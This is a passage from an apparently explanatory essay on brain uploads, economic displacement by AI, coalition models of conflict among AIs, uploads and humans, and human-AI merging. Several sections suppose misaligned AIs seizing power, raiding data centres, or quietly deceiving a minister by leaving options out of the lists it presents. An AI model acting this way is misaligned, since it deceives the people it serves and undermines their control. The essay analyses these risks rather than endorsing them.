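Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He wrote that a reasonable hope is "quite different" from telling people not to worry, and that even if humans survive the upload era, he can say little about what comes afterwards. Caplan responded that guarantees were irrelevant. He had argued that humans would probably be wiped out a year into the era, and he asked Hanson to say what was wrong with that argument.

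Caplan overstates his 40% figure, which is less than an even chance, though a second year at the same risk would bring the total to 64%. Hanson's reply doesn't answer him, because Hanson expects the upload era to last a year or two and the 40% applies to its first year. To defend the hope, Hanson would have to argue that the generations' risks are closely linked or that each generation's risk is far smaller than 0.5%.

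Caplan does not expect uploads to rob anyone, because he thinks their makers would choose to copy humble, obedient workaholics. He aims the calculation at Hanson's picture, in which uploads have ordinary human motives. If Caplan is right about obedience, humans without property would have more to fear from the uploads' owners than from the uploads.

### Taxes and limits on copying

The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson had given politics far too small a role. In a 2004 book, he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and Hanson objected on a mailing list two years later. Their exchange appeared as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

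Hughes argued that most people would not trust their shares to make up for lost wages. He wanted a universal basic income, redistribution from rich to poor, and strong regulation to slow the transition if the economy began doubling every few weeks. He also favoured limits on copying, arguing that people who don't exist yet have no rights, so a law that prevents a copy wrongs nobody. Hanson disagreed, because he counts creating a life worth living as a good, and a law that substantially raised uploads' wages would prevent most of them from existing.

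Hanson denied that he opposed redistribution. His 1994 paper had proposed that, if politicians had to act, they tax uploads and their copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. But he had added that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. In the earlier illustration, a human with $15,000 a year has a higher income than an upload with $10,000, but may still be unable to pay the rent. Hanson asked Hughes more than once which of the two he meant by "the poor". Hughes answered that he could favour a roughly equal society without settling every case.

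Hanson and Hughes came closer to agreement on enforcement. Hanson imagined that hardware for one upload costs $1 a year and that the law sets a wage of $100 a year. An owner who needed 10,000 workers would then spend $1 million a year if he obeyed the law. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself, he would spend $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies would not report him. Inspectors would need access to every computer able to run an upload efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hughes accepted that this would require global governance. He hoped that cheaper surveillance would make enforcement affordable, and wanted voters to decide whether enforcement was worth the loss of privacy.

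A basic income could support humans without anyone having to count uploads or raise their pay. Paying 8 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion a year, nearly three quarters of the world's present output of roughly $110 trillion. After output had doubled twelve times, the same payment would take about 0.02% of it. Even that could be difficult to collect, because humans in other countries would have no vote in the few dense cities where Hanson expects uploads to crowd.

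Hanson suggested that people who refuse to become uploads have a weaker claim to help, since uploads are cheaper to support. Hughes agreed, and said he makes the same argument about disabled people who turn down a cure. But he saw a political danger in describing everyone who stays biological as undeserving, and thought that uploads and humans needed a more attractive way to think about living together.

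### If the workers are AIs

Copying works almost the same way for AIs as for uploads. Anyone with enough computers can run more copies of an AI, and if several companies sell equally good ones, the price of the work falls towards the cost of computing. A company with no competitors could charge more. The effect on the wages of humans whose jobs the AI can do is much the same as with uploads. Hanson wrote in 1994 that people should prepare for AI as he advised them to prepare for uploads, by moving their wealth out of future wages and into a range of assets.

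It is less certain that AIs would take every job. In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson explains that uploads are so similar to humans that if they were much better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all of them. Machines that are very unlike humans could more plausibly leave people many jobs. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. The experts who remain in an occupation can earn more if machines take over its simpler parts, but if machines take over the hardest parts, the remaining work needs less expertise. An upload would take over the whole job, leaving no tasks for people.

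Physical work could also keep wages up. The podcast Justified Posteriors discusses a model, co-written by Konrad Kording, that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In the model, output and wages level off even if AI grows without limit. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* counters the fear of poverty with a historical example. Farm labourers in colonial New England would have wrongly expected ruin if someone had described the combine harvester to them. But their descendants found work that harvesters couldn't do. Hanson's conclusion about wages would apply to AI only once machines could also learn the new jobs, including the physical ones, for less than it costs to feed a person.

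The protection humans would get from sharing institutions with uploads carries over least well to AIs. Hanson says in a 1994 footnote that his advice to integrate uploads also applies to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt". But an upload would remember a human life and have savings and a retirement to lose, while an AI might have none of these. A misaligned AI might respect property only while it was too weak to do without courts and trading partners. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), expects only a modest difference between uploads and other AIs, because employers would copy the most robot-like people. In that case, humans would rely on the workers' obedience whether the workers were uploads or AIs, and a misaligned AI would not be obedient.

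Events have not followed the order Hanson expected. *The Age of Em* assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. In his talk, he reported that veteran AI researchers had seen their fields cover only 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, a pace that implied two to four more centuries. AI has moved much faster since then. Hanson also predicted, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* on Overcoming Bias, that cheap uploads would take back many mental tasks that people had lost to computers. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues instead that uploads are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work.

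If the post is right, uploads that arrived late would be in the same position as biological humans. If AI could do the lawyer's work for $1,000 of computing a year, an upload that needed $10,000 of hardware could not earn enough to support itself. No lender would finance a copy, and the upload would have to live on savings or charity. Uploads would then have little economic power.

Hanson still discusses the upload scenario, as in his 2026 talk *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event. His main practical proposal for AI is a form of insurance, described in his Overcoming Bias post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. A contract would define an event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. A fund of shares, bonds and property would then issue two certificates for each unit it held. If the event happens by a fixed date, the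 first certificate becomes the whole unit; otherwise the second does. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second. As the date approached, workers would switch to certificates with later dates.

He estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That is the fair price for a single payment of $30,000, which would yield only $1,500 a year if invested at 5%. If the job never came back, replacing the full wage at that return would take $600,000, and the fair premium would be $6,000 a year, a fifth of the worker's pay. The $300 policy is enough only if the assets rise sharply in value when the jobs disappear, as they do in his upload economy.

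The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment harmed society. Hanson answered that the harm would be smaller if more people had insurance. That is plausible if the harm is unrest among the unemployed. But if AIs or their owners stopped honouring human property, the certificates would be worthless however many people held them.

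## Whose side would uploads take?

Biological humans in an upload economy would depend on uploads to respect their property. In a conflict with misaligned AIs, they might also depend on uploads for their lives. This could happen only if many uploads existed before any AI could take control, which is unlikely on current forecasts. If they did, uploads would be a third party, with some reasons to side with humans and others to side with AIs.

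### What uploads would share with each side

On the day of the scan, an accurate upload would want whatever the scanned person wanted. An uploaded engineer would love her husband and daughter, remember her parents' house, and probably be as alarmed by a misaligned AI as her colleagues were. But if technicians filled gaps in a poor scan with software trained to behave usefully, the result might do the engineer's job well without caring about the people she loved.

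She would immediately need chips, electricity and cooling instead of farmland and clean water. Whoever controlled her hardware could pause, copy or delete her. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might torture millions of copies into slavery, and that the torture would leave no physical evidence. AIs also run on chips that people can switch off, so uploads and AIs would both gain from secure data centres and from laws against deleting minds.

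The law might push uploads and AIs closer together. Gizmodo raises the possibility that an emulation would not count as a person and would have no protection against destructive editing. Such an upload would have the same legal status as an AI, even if she remembered being human.

Needing the same things can also make two groups rivals. A misaligned AI that wanted more computing power would have a stronger reason to evict uploads from a data centre than to evict farmers from a valley. Uploads would therefore have their own reason to fear such an AI, even if they no longer cared about humans.

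### Hanson's case for integration

In a 1994 essay, Hanson considers the fear that uploads would refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's capital. He replies that children could do much the same by refusing to repay their student loans or to pay for their parents' pensions, yet such revolts are rare. He also gives the example of short people, who don't revolt against tall people because they have tall friends and fear being the next target. He thinks well-integrated uploads would hold back for the same reasons, but notes that slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled, as have ethnic minorities governed by other ethnicities.

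Hanson recommends integration and warns against banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic" to avoid shocking people. He thinks it especially unwise to tax uploads very heavily or treat them as property.

Hanson's historical evidence is mixed. The segregated groups that rebelled were usually oppressed as well, so it is hard to tell how much the separation contributed. Slaves often lived in their owners' houses. Integration has also failed to prevent mass killing. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi lived as neighbours and often intermarried, yet Hutu extremists began a genocide a month after the date on Hanson's essay.

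Uploads would also have less reason than short people to fear being killed next. Height varies continuously, so anyone who starts killing tall people has no obvious place to stop. The difference between a brain and a chip is much sharper, so uploads could attack everyone with a biological brain without making themselves targets.

Even successful integration would only give uploads a reason not to attack humans, and they would need a further reason to defend humans against AIs. They might have one if they shared institutions with humans, since an AI that destroyed the banks and courts would also destroy the uploads' savings and legal protection. But uploads could lose that reason if the AI offered to honour their property rights and cancel only those of humans.

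### Would early uploads be integrated?

Speed would make integration hard. If the engineer ran a thousand times faster than her husband, an hour-long phone call would take about six weeks of her time. She could slow down for the call, but her uploaded colleagues would then get six weeks ahead of her. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time. This right would protect her marriage, but an employer who pays for fast work might not hire anyone who used it.

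Hanson also describes uploads with bodies about 7 millimetres tall that move 260 times faster than people. Billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise building. They could meet biological humans on a screen, but the two populations would share few offices or neighbourhoods.

The first uploads might not have many human friends. Scanning destroys the brain, so the volunteers would have to be dead or willing to die. Hanson suggests that many would be cryonics patients, people whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of later revival. By the time anyone uploaded them, most of the people they had loved might be dead. A company that had paid for the scans would also want to prevent piracy, most obviously by keeping the uploads on locked servers with few outside contacts.

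Voting rights would also be difficult to settle. If every copy had a vote, one company could quickly make enough copies to form a majority of voters. Denying copies the vote would make uploads the kind of excluded class that Hanson warns against creating. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds whose claims to resources and influence could be far stronger than any human's, partly because they could be mass-produced. They have recommended exploring a bargain in which digital minds receive 99.99% of society's resources and humans 0.01%. Once the world economy had doubled about thirteen times, the human share would cover a basic income of $10,000 a year.

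Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that uploads would probably be safer if they arrived early, because slower processors would make their impact more gradual. They are less confident that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them would produce a larger initial population of uploads. Hanson also prefers an early start, arguing that the longer the delay, the cheaper copies become, until billions of copies of the first few dozen people fill almost every job.

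Demand for AI is making computers faster and more plentiful, while neuroscience lags behind. Uploads would therefore probably arrive when computing power is already plentiful, and people could quickly make many copies from a few successful scans. Society would have little time to get used to uploads, and most uploads would have close copies of themselves for company.

### Shulman's superorganisms

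In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that uploads might end up loyal mainly to their own copies. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups because they can delete their members freely.

The simplest advantage comes from avoiding fatigue. Suppose the engineer works eight hours a day at an average of half her best rate. A day of computing then yields as much as four hours of her best work. If her employer saves her state when she is at her sharpest, runs a copy for an hour, deletes it and starts another, the same day of computing yields nearly twenty-four. Shulman estimates that this method might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. For longer tasks, the employer could save a new state after a copy had learned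 what the job required. A member of a superorganism would accept being deleted, whereas an upload who cared about her own survival would try to escape.

Training offers a larger and more lasting gain. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free their hardware. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so this method depends on the superorganism being able to delete the failed copies.

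Shulman thinks some people would agree to all this. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Roughly a third thought that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who believes the person survives might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do, provided that another copy carried on their lives. Shulman recognises that believing one would survive the machine isn't quite the same as accepting deletion while one's copies live on. But if one willing person can be copied to make a million workers, the average person's opinion matters little.

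Superorganisms would then spread through competition. If an upload's wage has fallen to the $10,000 a year that her hardware costs, she has nothing left over. A lineage that gets twice as much work from the same chip can offer the chip's owner $15,000 and still make a profit, so she loses her place. If a country forbade superorganisms but its rival allowed them and doubled its economy every few weeks as a result, the rival's economy would be eight times larger after three doublings. Governments that saw this coming might drop their bans.

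Superorganisms could also take risks in war that other populations would not. Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Each individual would face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked, while the superorganisms could replace their losses from saved copies after building new hardware with what they captured. This assumes that something worth capturing survives the attack. If it does, biological humans would have reason to worry about a superorganism even as an ally, because it might choose a strategy that only beings with backups could survive.

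### How resetting stops value drift

People's values change with experience, so copies with different experiences would come to want different things. Superorganisms could prevent this by resetting. They would save one upload's state, then test copies of it in staged situations and inspect the software directly until they were sure of its loyalties. Each working copy would run for a limited time before a fresh copy of the same state replaced it. Every copy of the engineer would start with the loyalties she had when she was saved, and stop before those loyalties could change much.

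A government could staff its army, civil service and police with such copies, and even assign one to watch each resident. Shulman says this could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Rival superorganisms could also use resetting to enforce treaties. Members of their joint inspection teams could send only short, public messages, and regular resets would stop them from taking military secrets home.

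AIs could take part on the same terms as uploads because they are also software, but biological humans could not, because nobody can reset a human inspector's memory. Uploads might therefore find it easier to make enforceable agreements with AIs than with humans. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to leave humans out of their agreements for much the same reason.

Resetting would preserve affection for humans just as it would any other attitude. Every copy of the engineer would love her husband and her seven-year-old daughter. But the daughter would grow up and the husband would eventually die, and the copies would go on loving them as they were when the engineer's state was saved. Resetting also doesn't determine whose state a superorganism saves. If competition rewards a lineage with no attachment to humans, resetting will preserve that indifference.

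### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values. Contracts can help parties with different values coordinate, and even identical values don't guarantee good coordination. He observes that loyalty in nature and in human organisations is stronger on small scales than on large ones. For example, the parts of a brain work together more closely than the members of a species do, and a team has more in common than a nation.

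Hanson also questions whether sharing values is easy. He thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, whereas Shulman seems to him to picture them as a small file that every part of a large system could easily store. If copies adapt to different jobs, their values may adapt too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

A superorganism that constantly resets its copies to one template gets workers who are good on average but worse at each job than a specialist. One copy might spend a year on bridges and another a year on engines, but there may be no way to merge them into one mind that knows both. Hanson adds that evolution has already fitted people for loyal teams, so pushing them further towards total loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as their mental agility.

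He argues that property, contracts and trade can provide most of the economic gains. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced starvation on similar terms. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other lineages, and applying those rights among copies of one person would cost little extra. He concludes that uploads might, at most, form somewhat larger organisations than humans do.

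Hanson's objections make a single world-spanning superorganism seem less likely, but they are weaker against large lineages. He accepts that workers copied from one intensively trained upload would find it a little easier to agree on values, and in his 1994 essay he imagines billions of copies of a few dozen people. If 5 billion uploads came from 50 people, each lineage would average 100 million members, as many as a large country. He also warned in that essay that some families of copies might fight constantly, and that members of a million-copy family might try hard to differ from one another. But even a loose alliance within such a family could be a military power.

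The law might strengthen these alliances. Hanson suggests that courts could hold all copies of a person responsible for a crime that any of them commits, with insurance to spread the cost. Each copy would then have a reason to police the others, and the copies would share a legal identity as well as a past.

### How uploads could lose human values

Selection can change a population's values even if no individual's values change. Suppose 99 of the first 100 uploads spend time and money on their biological families, and so can double their numbers only every two months. The hundredth spends neither on hers, so her lineage doubles every month. It makes up 39% of the population after one year and 98% after two.

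Hanson expects this kind of selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, and to eliminate "frills" that don't pay for themselves. He expects uploads to become less afraid of death, though he thinks the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. His prediction is hard to reconcile with his hopes for integration, because friendship with slow, expensive biological humans looks like a frill. Competition could therefore weaken one of the ties that were supposed to keep the peace. Commercial ties would last longer, at least while humans had capital to lend.

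Editing could change values much faster. An experimenter could restart the same saved mind repeatedly and try a different change each time. Hanson mentions the equivalent of mind-altering drugs, and even torture, as crude methods that someone would probably use if they worked. He doesn't recommend them, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would give employers what they wanted. But an owner who found the engineer distracted could try 10,000 alterations and keep a version that no longer asked about her daughter. That version would take her owner's side in a conflict. If a misaligned AI controlled the hardware, it could edit her in the same way.

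Shulman thinks competition could force even reluctant lineages to accept risky alterations, because those that refused might fall below subsistence. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that unrestrained competition among emulations could remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. Shulman proposes carefully choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads, so that benevolent ones form the first superorganisms and then agree to restrain competition.

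*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, describes emulation as an unstable stage, but one that might help people build safe AI. If so, uploads would be most useful to humans soon after they were created, while they still resembled the people they were copied from.

### A contest among three parties

Coalition theory is one way to study what uploads would do if they cared only about power. Suppose AIs have 4 units of power, uploads 3 and humans 2, and the stronger side always wins. Any two parties can then beat the third, because even the two weakest, uploads and humans, have 5 units together against the AIs' 4.

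Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, expresses two sociological theories of such contests mathematically. William Gamson assumed that allies expect to divide the winnings in proportion to the power they contribute. Each party therefore prefers the winning coalition with the least total power. The table shows the resulting shares and how many times each alliance formed in an experiment by Vinacke and Arkoff (1957).

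| Alliance | Total power | AIs' share | Uploads' share | Humans' share | Games out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs and uploads | 7 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 9 |
| AIs and humans | 6 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 20 |
| Uploads and humans | 5 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 59 |

Gamson's theory predicts that uploads and humans will ally, because each gets more by joining the other than by joining AIs.

Theodore Caplow assumed that each party wants to control as many of the others as possible, and that a stronger ally controls a weaker one. Uploads allied with humans would control both the humans and the defeated AIs. Uploads allied with AIs would control only the humans, and the AIs would control the uploads. Humans would be the junior partner in either alliance, so Caplow's theory does not predict whether they would side with uploads or AIs. In his version, the weakest party decides the outcome, so the humans'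 choice matters most.

Vinacke and Arkoff's subjects played a board game in which each throw of a die moved every player forward by the number thrown times the player's weight. The winner received 100 points, and players could pool their weights if they agreed how to split the prize. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players allied in about two thirds of the games. In 2 games nobody formed an alliance. The result supports Gamson's prediction, but the players risked only points, and alliances were binding until the game ended.

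Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, assume instead that allies can't make binding promises, and they reach a very different conclusion. Once uploads and humans had eliminated the AIs, uploads would have 3 units of power to the humans' 2 and could eliminate the humans too. Humans who foresaw this would refuse the alliance. The same reasoning rules out every other two-party alliance, because the stronger ally could always turn on the weaker. All three parties would therefore survive and divide resources in proportion to their power, with 22% going to humans. On these assumptions, the AIs' continued existence protects humans from the uploads.

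In this theory, an alliance of two can hold only if the allies are equally strong. Uploads could try to arrange that by giving humans half a unit of their power, perhaps as control of some data centres, so that each side had 2.5. Together they could still beat the AIs, and neither could eliminate the other afterwards. The balance would be fragile, since uploads could upset it by making more copies.

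If the AIs have 6 units instead, they win alone and have no need to offer anyone a share, because uploads and humans together have only 5. The uploads' choice becomes irrelevant once the AIs exceed 5 units, a gain of a little over 25%. If AI power doubled every year while the others' stayed the same, this would take about four months. Uploads and humans who expected it would have a reason to strike early, which is the danger Goldstein describes when the balance of power is shifting.

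The power of uploads could grow quickly too. If they copied themselves until they had 7 units of power, against 4 for the AIs and 2 for humans, they could defeat both and wouldn't need to take either side. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that highly intelligent uploads would find a way to take all the income of biological humans unless the uploads chose to support them.

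### What the three-party model leaves out

Treating AIs as one party may be a mistake, and divisions among them can help or harm humans. Acemoglu and colleagues work through two examples with four parties, which could represent humans, uploads and two rival groups of AIs. When the parties' powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker parties eliminate the strongest and then keep one another in check. When the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three stronger parties eliminate the weakest. If humans were the weakest party, they would be destroyed even though the AIs were divided. Uploads might also be divided, since each lineage could make its own bargain.

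Trust is also missing, except at the two extremes of a binding promise and no trust at all. A real alliance would fall somewhere between them. Many uploads would have living relatives among the humans, and some would keep a promise to them even to their own disadvantage. Humans might still hesitate to trust uploads, because they could not easily tell a loyal upload from one whose owner had edited her to seem loyal. Uploads would also have doubts about humans if humans had treated them as property.

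The model also assumes that power adds up, so an ally with 3 units always contributes 3. Uploads might be very vulnerable despite their numbers. Scientific American points out that if they crowded into a few enormous cities, as Hanson expects, a handful of large bombs could kill them all. Theft could be as dangerous as bombing. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. An AI that broke into the uploads' data centres could delete those who opposed it and run more copies of those who didn't. The uploads' 3 units would then count towards the AI's power, whichever side the uploads had chosen.

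## Would a person joined to an AI still act for themselves?

Someone who controlled an upload's hardware could edit her to change her loyalties. A living person who relied on an AI to think might change sides without being edited, if the AI gradually took over most of the person's decisions. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, among others, have nevertheless proposed that humans merge with AI to keep their place in a world of smarter machines. If merging worked, the most capable minds would be partly human and would have little reason to fight humans, but if it failed, a misaligned AI could act through people whom everyone else still counted as human.

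### The case for merging

In April 2017 Musk wrote that his aspiration for Neuralink was to "avoid AI becoming other" (Shen 2017). He worries that AIs will otherwise treat humans as humans have treated apes. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that people became much smarter than other primates and then pushed them into small habitats. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he told an audience in Dubai that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem", which is the problem of making AIs do what people want once the AIs are more capable than people.

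Musk explained his reasoning more fully in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He divides the brain into a limbic system, which produces desires such as hunger, and a cortex, which thinks and plans. In his account, the cortex is much smarter but works largely to satisfy the limbic system. Phones and computers form a third layer that serves both, so he regards people as cyborgs already. He suggests that a benign AI might simply be a more powerful third layer, with humans as its "source of will".

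In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains or just become "really close friends with a chatbot", and that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", according to The Debrief. He also expected that two separate species would come into conflict. He is calmer in a later essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, where he predicts that many people will go on living much as they do now, while some decide to "plug in". On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that augment people, not entities that replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with his 2017 post.

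The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further than either. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that humans and their machines would eventually become impossible to tell apart, and that the non-biological part of human intelligence would become far more powerful than the biological part. He considered the result still human, though most of its thinking would happen outside any brain.

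### Three kinds of merging

People use the word "merging" for at least three different changes, and a person might keep control in one and lose it in another.

The mildest way of joining a person to an AI is to give them faster access to a tool. Erler and Müller (2025) point out in *AI as IA* that a calculator doesn't make its user better at arithmetic, because it does the arithmetic for them. An implant that let someone consult a chatbot by thought would save typing, but the person would still ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

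Another kind is shared control, in which the AI helps to form the decision. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call such processes "midtended" because they fall somewhere between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside objects. For example, a novelist might accept a paragraph that an AI proposes, then change her plot to fit it. She approved every sentence, but the story is no longer the one she planned.

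Gradual replacement is the most radical option. Surgeons would swap small parts of a brain for devices until little or none of the original remained. If every device did exactly what the old tissue had done, the person would go on wanting and choosing as before, and the result would resemble an upload made slowly. But such devices would not make anyone smarter. To compete with AI, the person would need parts that worked differently from the originals, and nobody knows how different they could be before the person's aims changed too.

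A faster connection to a superhuman AI would not be enough to support Musk's argument, because the person would still think at human speed and the AI would still be far ahead. The pair could keep up with other AIs only if the AI did most of the thinking.

### Can a tool be part of a mind?

Perhaps this wouldn't matter if the AI's thinking counted as the person's own. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that minds can extend beyond the body. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their example. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has dementia, so he looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind.

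They rely on a parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes. A process that would clearly count as part of thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens outside it. *Enacting Media* lists reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility among the conditions an object must meet, so a library Otto visited once a year would probably fail. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Andy Clark*, Clark's 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI* applied the theory to AI that produces text and images. On this view, a woman could act for herself while an AI did much of her reasoning, just as Otto acts for himself while relying on his notebook for memory.

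Critics reply that a thing can be closely connected to thinking without being part of it. Philosophers call this the coupling-constitution objection. A brain can't think without the oxygen that the lungs supply, but nobody concludes that lungs think. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival theory, embedded cognition, which holds that outside tools remain part of the environment. On this theory, Otto's notebook would be a tool he uses very well, not part of his mind.

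The objection is serious for the theory of mind, but Otto could lose control whichever side is right. If a prankster changed the address in the notebook to 73rd Street, Otto would walk to the wrong place whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. In their original paper, Clark and Chalmers considered a further condition, that Otto had consciously accepted the information earlier. His notebook usually meets this condition because he wrote the entries himself. A chatbot produces sentences that its user has never considered, and the user did not direct its training. Otto's case is therefore a stronger argument for an AI that reminds people of what they already believe than for one that tells them what to do.

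Clark also assumes that the human organism is the core of an extended mind and "currently the most active element" in it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this view but questions whether it always holds. The article proposes a reverse arrangement called human-extended machine cognition, in which the machine is the core and a person extends it. For example, a delivery app might choose the orders, the route and the deadlines, and use a courier for the physical work. If the app and the courier formed one mind, it would be odd to say that the courier was at its centre.

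### Ten bits a second

Musk proposes a faster connection as the remedy. In the podcast he says even a well-meaning AI would find humans so slow that communicating with one would be "like talking to a tree". In 2024 he thought implants might carry a million bits per second within about five years.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, doubt that people have anything like that much to send. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A fast typist shows how the estimate works. She types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, with about 5 characters in each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

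2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

A typist's information rate doesn't include how hard she hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text. Other activities give similar results. People memorise strings of binary digits at about 5 bits per second, play the video game StarCraft at expert level at 10, and speak at 39. Object recognition reaches 30 to 50, so 10 is typical rather than a strict limit. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant maker Paradromics, puts the bottleneck at under 50. Even at 50 bits per second, a person would use only 1/20,000 of the capacity of a one-megabit-per-second link.

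Musk has also cited 10 bits per second as the human rate, according to ITPro. He blames slow fingers, while Zheng and Meister think the mind is just as slow. Their best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it unseen. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, before making a move. If hands were the main obstacle, the solving should have taken far longer than the looking, but it took only about 7 seconds.

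Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, and that he could use a telephone instead. Some Neuralink users already control a cursor at roughly that rate. Jiang (2026) is more cautious in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* because all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies. People might form plans internally at a faster rate that nobody has measured.

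Jiang also explains why reading more of the brain might not help people express themselves. Neural activity includes words that a person considers and rejects, and movements that they prepare and then cancel. A person has to select and confirm a decoded word before it becomes something they have said. A device that waited for confirmation could go no faster than its user. If it acted on unconfirmed signals, it could go much faster, but it would sometimes do things the user had decided against. A megabit link would then mostly give software better clues about what its user might want.

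### Who chooses the options?

Software can make up for a slow user by doing most of the work and asking for approval. A 1,000-word report contains about 5,000 characters, or 5,000 bits by Zheng and Meister's estimate of one bit per character. A fast typist would take just over eight minutes to type it. If she instead gives an AI a 20-word instruction (100 bits) and picks the best of four drafts (2 bits), she supplies about 2% of the information in the report.

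That percentage alone is a poor measure of control. A general who approves or rejects a proposed attack contributes only one bit of information, but that decision may matter more than any other in the war. Her answer gives her control only if she knows what she is approving, and even then she is limited to the attacks that others propose.

Suppose an energy minister can choose one of 1,024 policies each second, and an AI draws up the list from 2⁴⁰ possible policies, about a trillion. Singling out one of those possible policies takes 40 bits. The AI settles 30 of them by making the list, and the minister settles the other 10. If a better AI can search 2⁶⁰ policies, it settles 50 of the 60 bits, and her share falls from a quarter to a sixth even though she chooses as fast as before.

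Her slowness alone would not stop her from getting the policy she wanted. If the first list divided all trillion policies into 1,024 groups, and each later list divided the group she had just chosen, she could reach any policy in four choices. Twenty Questions works the same way, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one thing from about a million. But the AI would have to include every policy in the lists and describe each group honestly. A misaligned AI could leave out every policy that limited the electricity supply to data centres, and the minister could choose for years without noticing. Faster implants wouldn't help, because she would only choose more quickly from the same incomplete lists.

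Musk's comparison with the brain is the best reason to think that the weaker partner could stay in charge. The cortex is more capable than the limbic system, yet it still pursues food and sex. But the two belong to one body and die with it. An AI could survive its human partner and might be working for millions of other people at the same time. Its aims would come from its training, and the connection wouldn't guarantee that they matched the user's.

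Altman wrote in 2017 that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when", as Dazed quotes him, and he considered this the beginning of the merge. On Musk's account, phones instead serve their owners' desires. Both can be true of the same phone, because an app may give people what they want while encouraging them to want more of it.

One way to find out which partner controls a pair is to change one partner's aims and see whether the pair acts differently. If the minister started to prefer cheap power over clean power, the recommendations should change too. If they stayed the same, the AI would be in control even if she approved every one. The test is less useful if the AI has shaped her aims, because she would then want whatever it recommended.

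### The company's share of control

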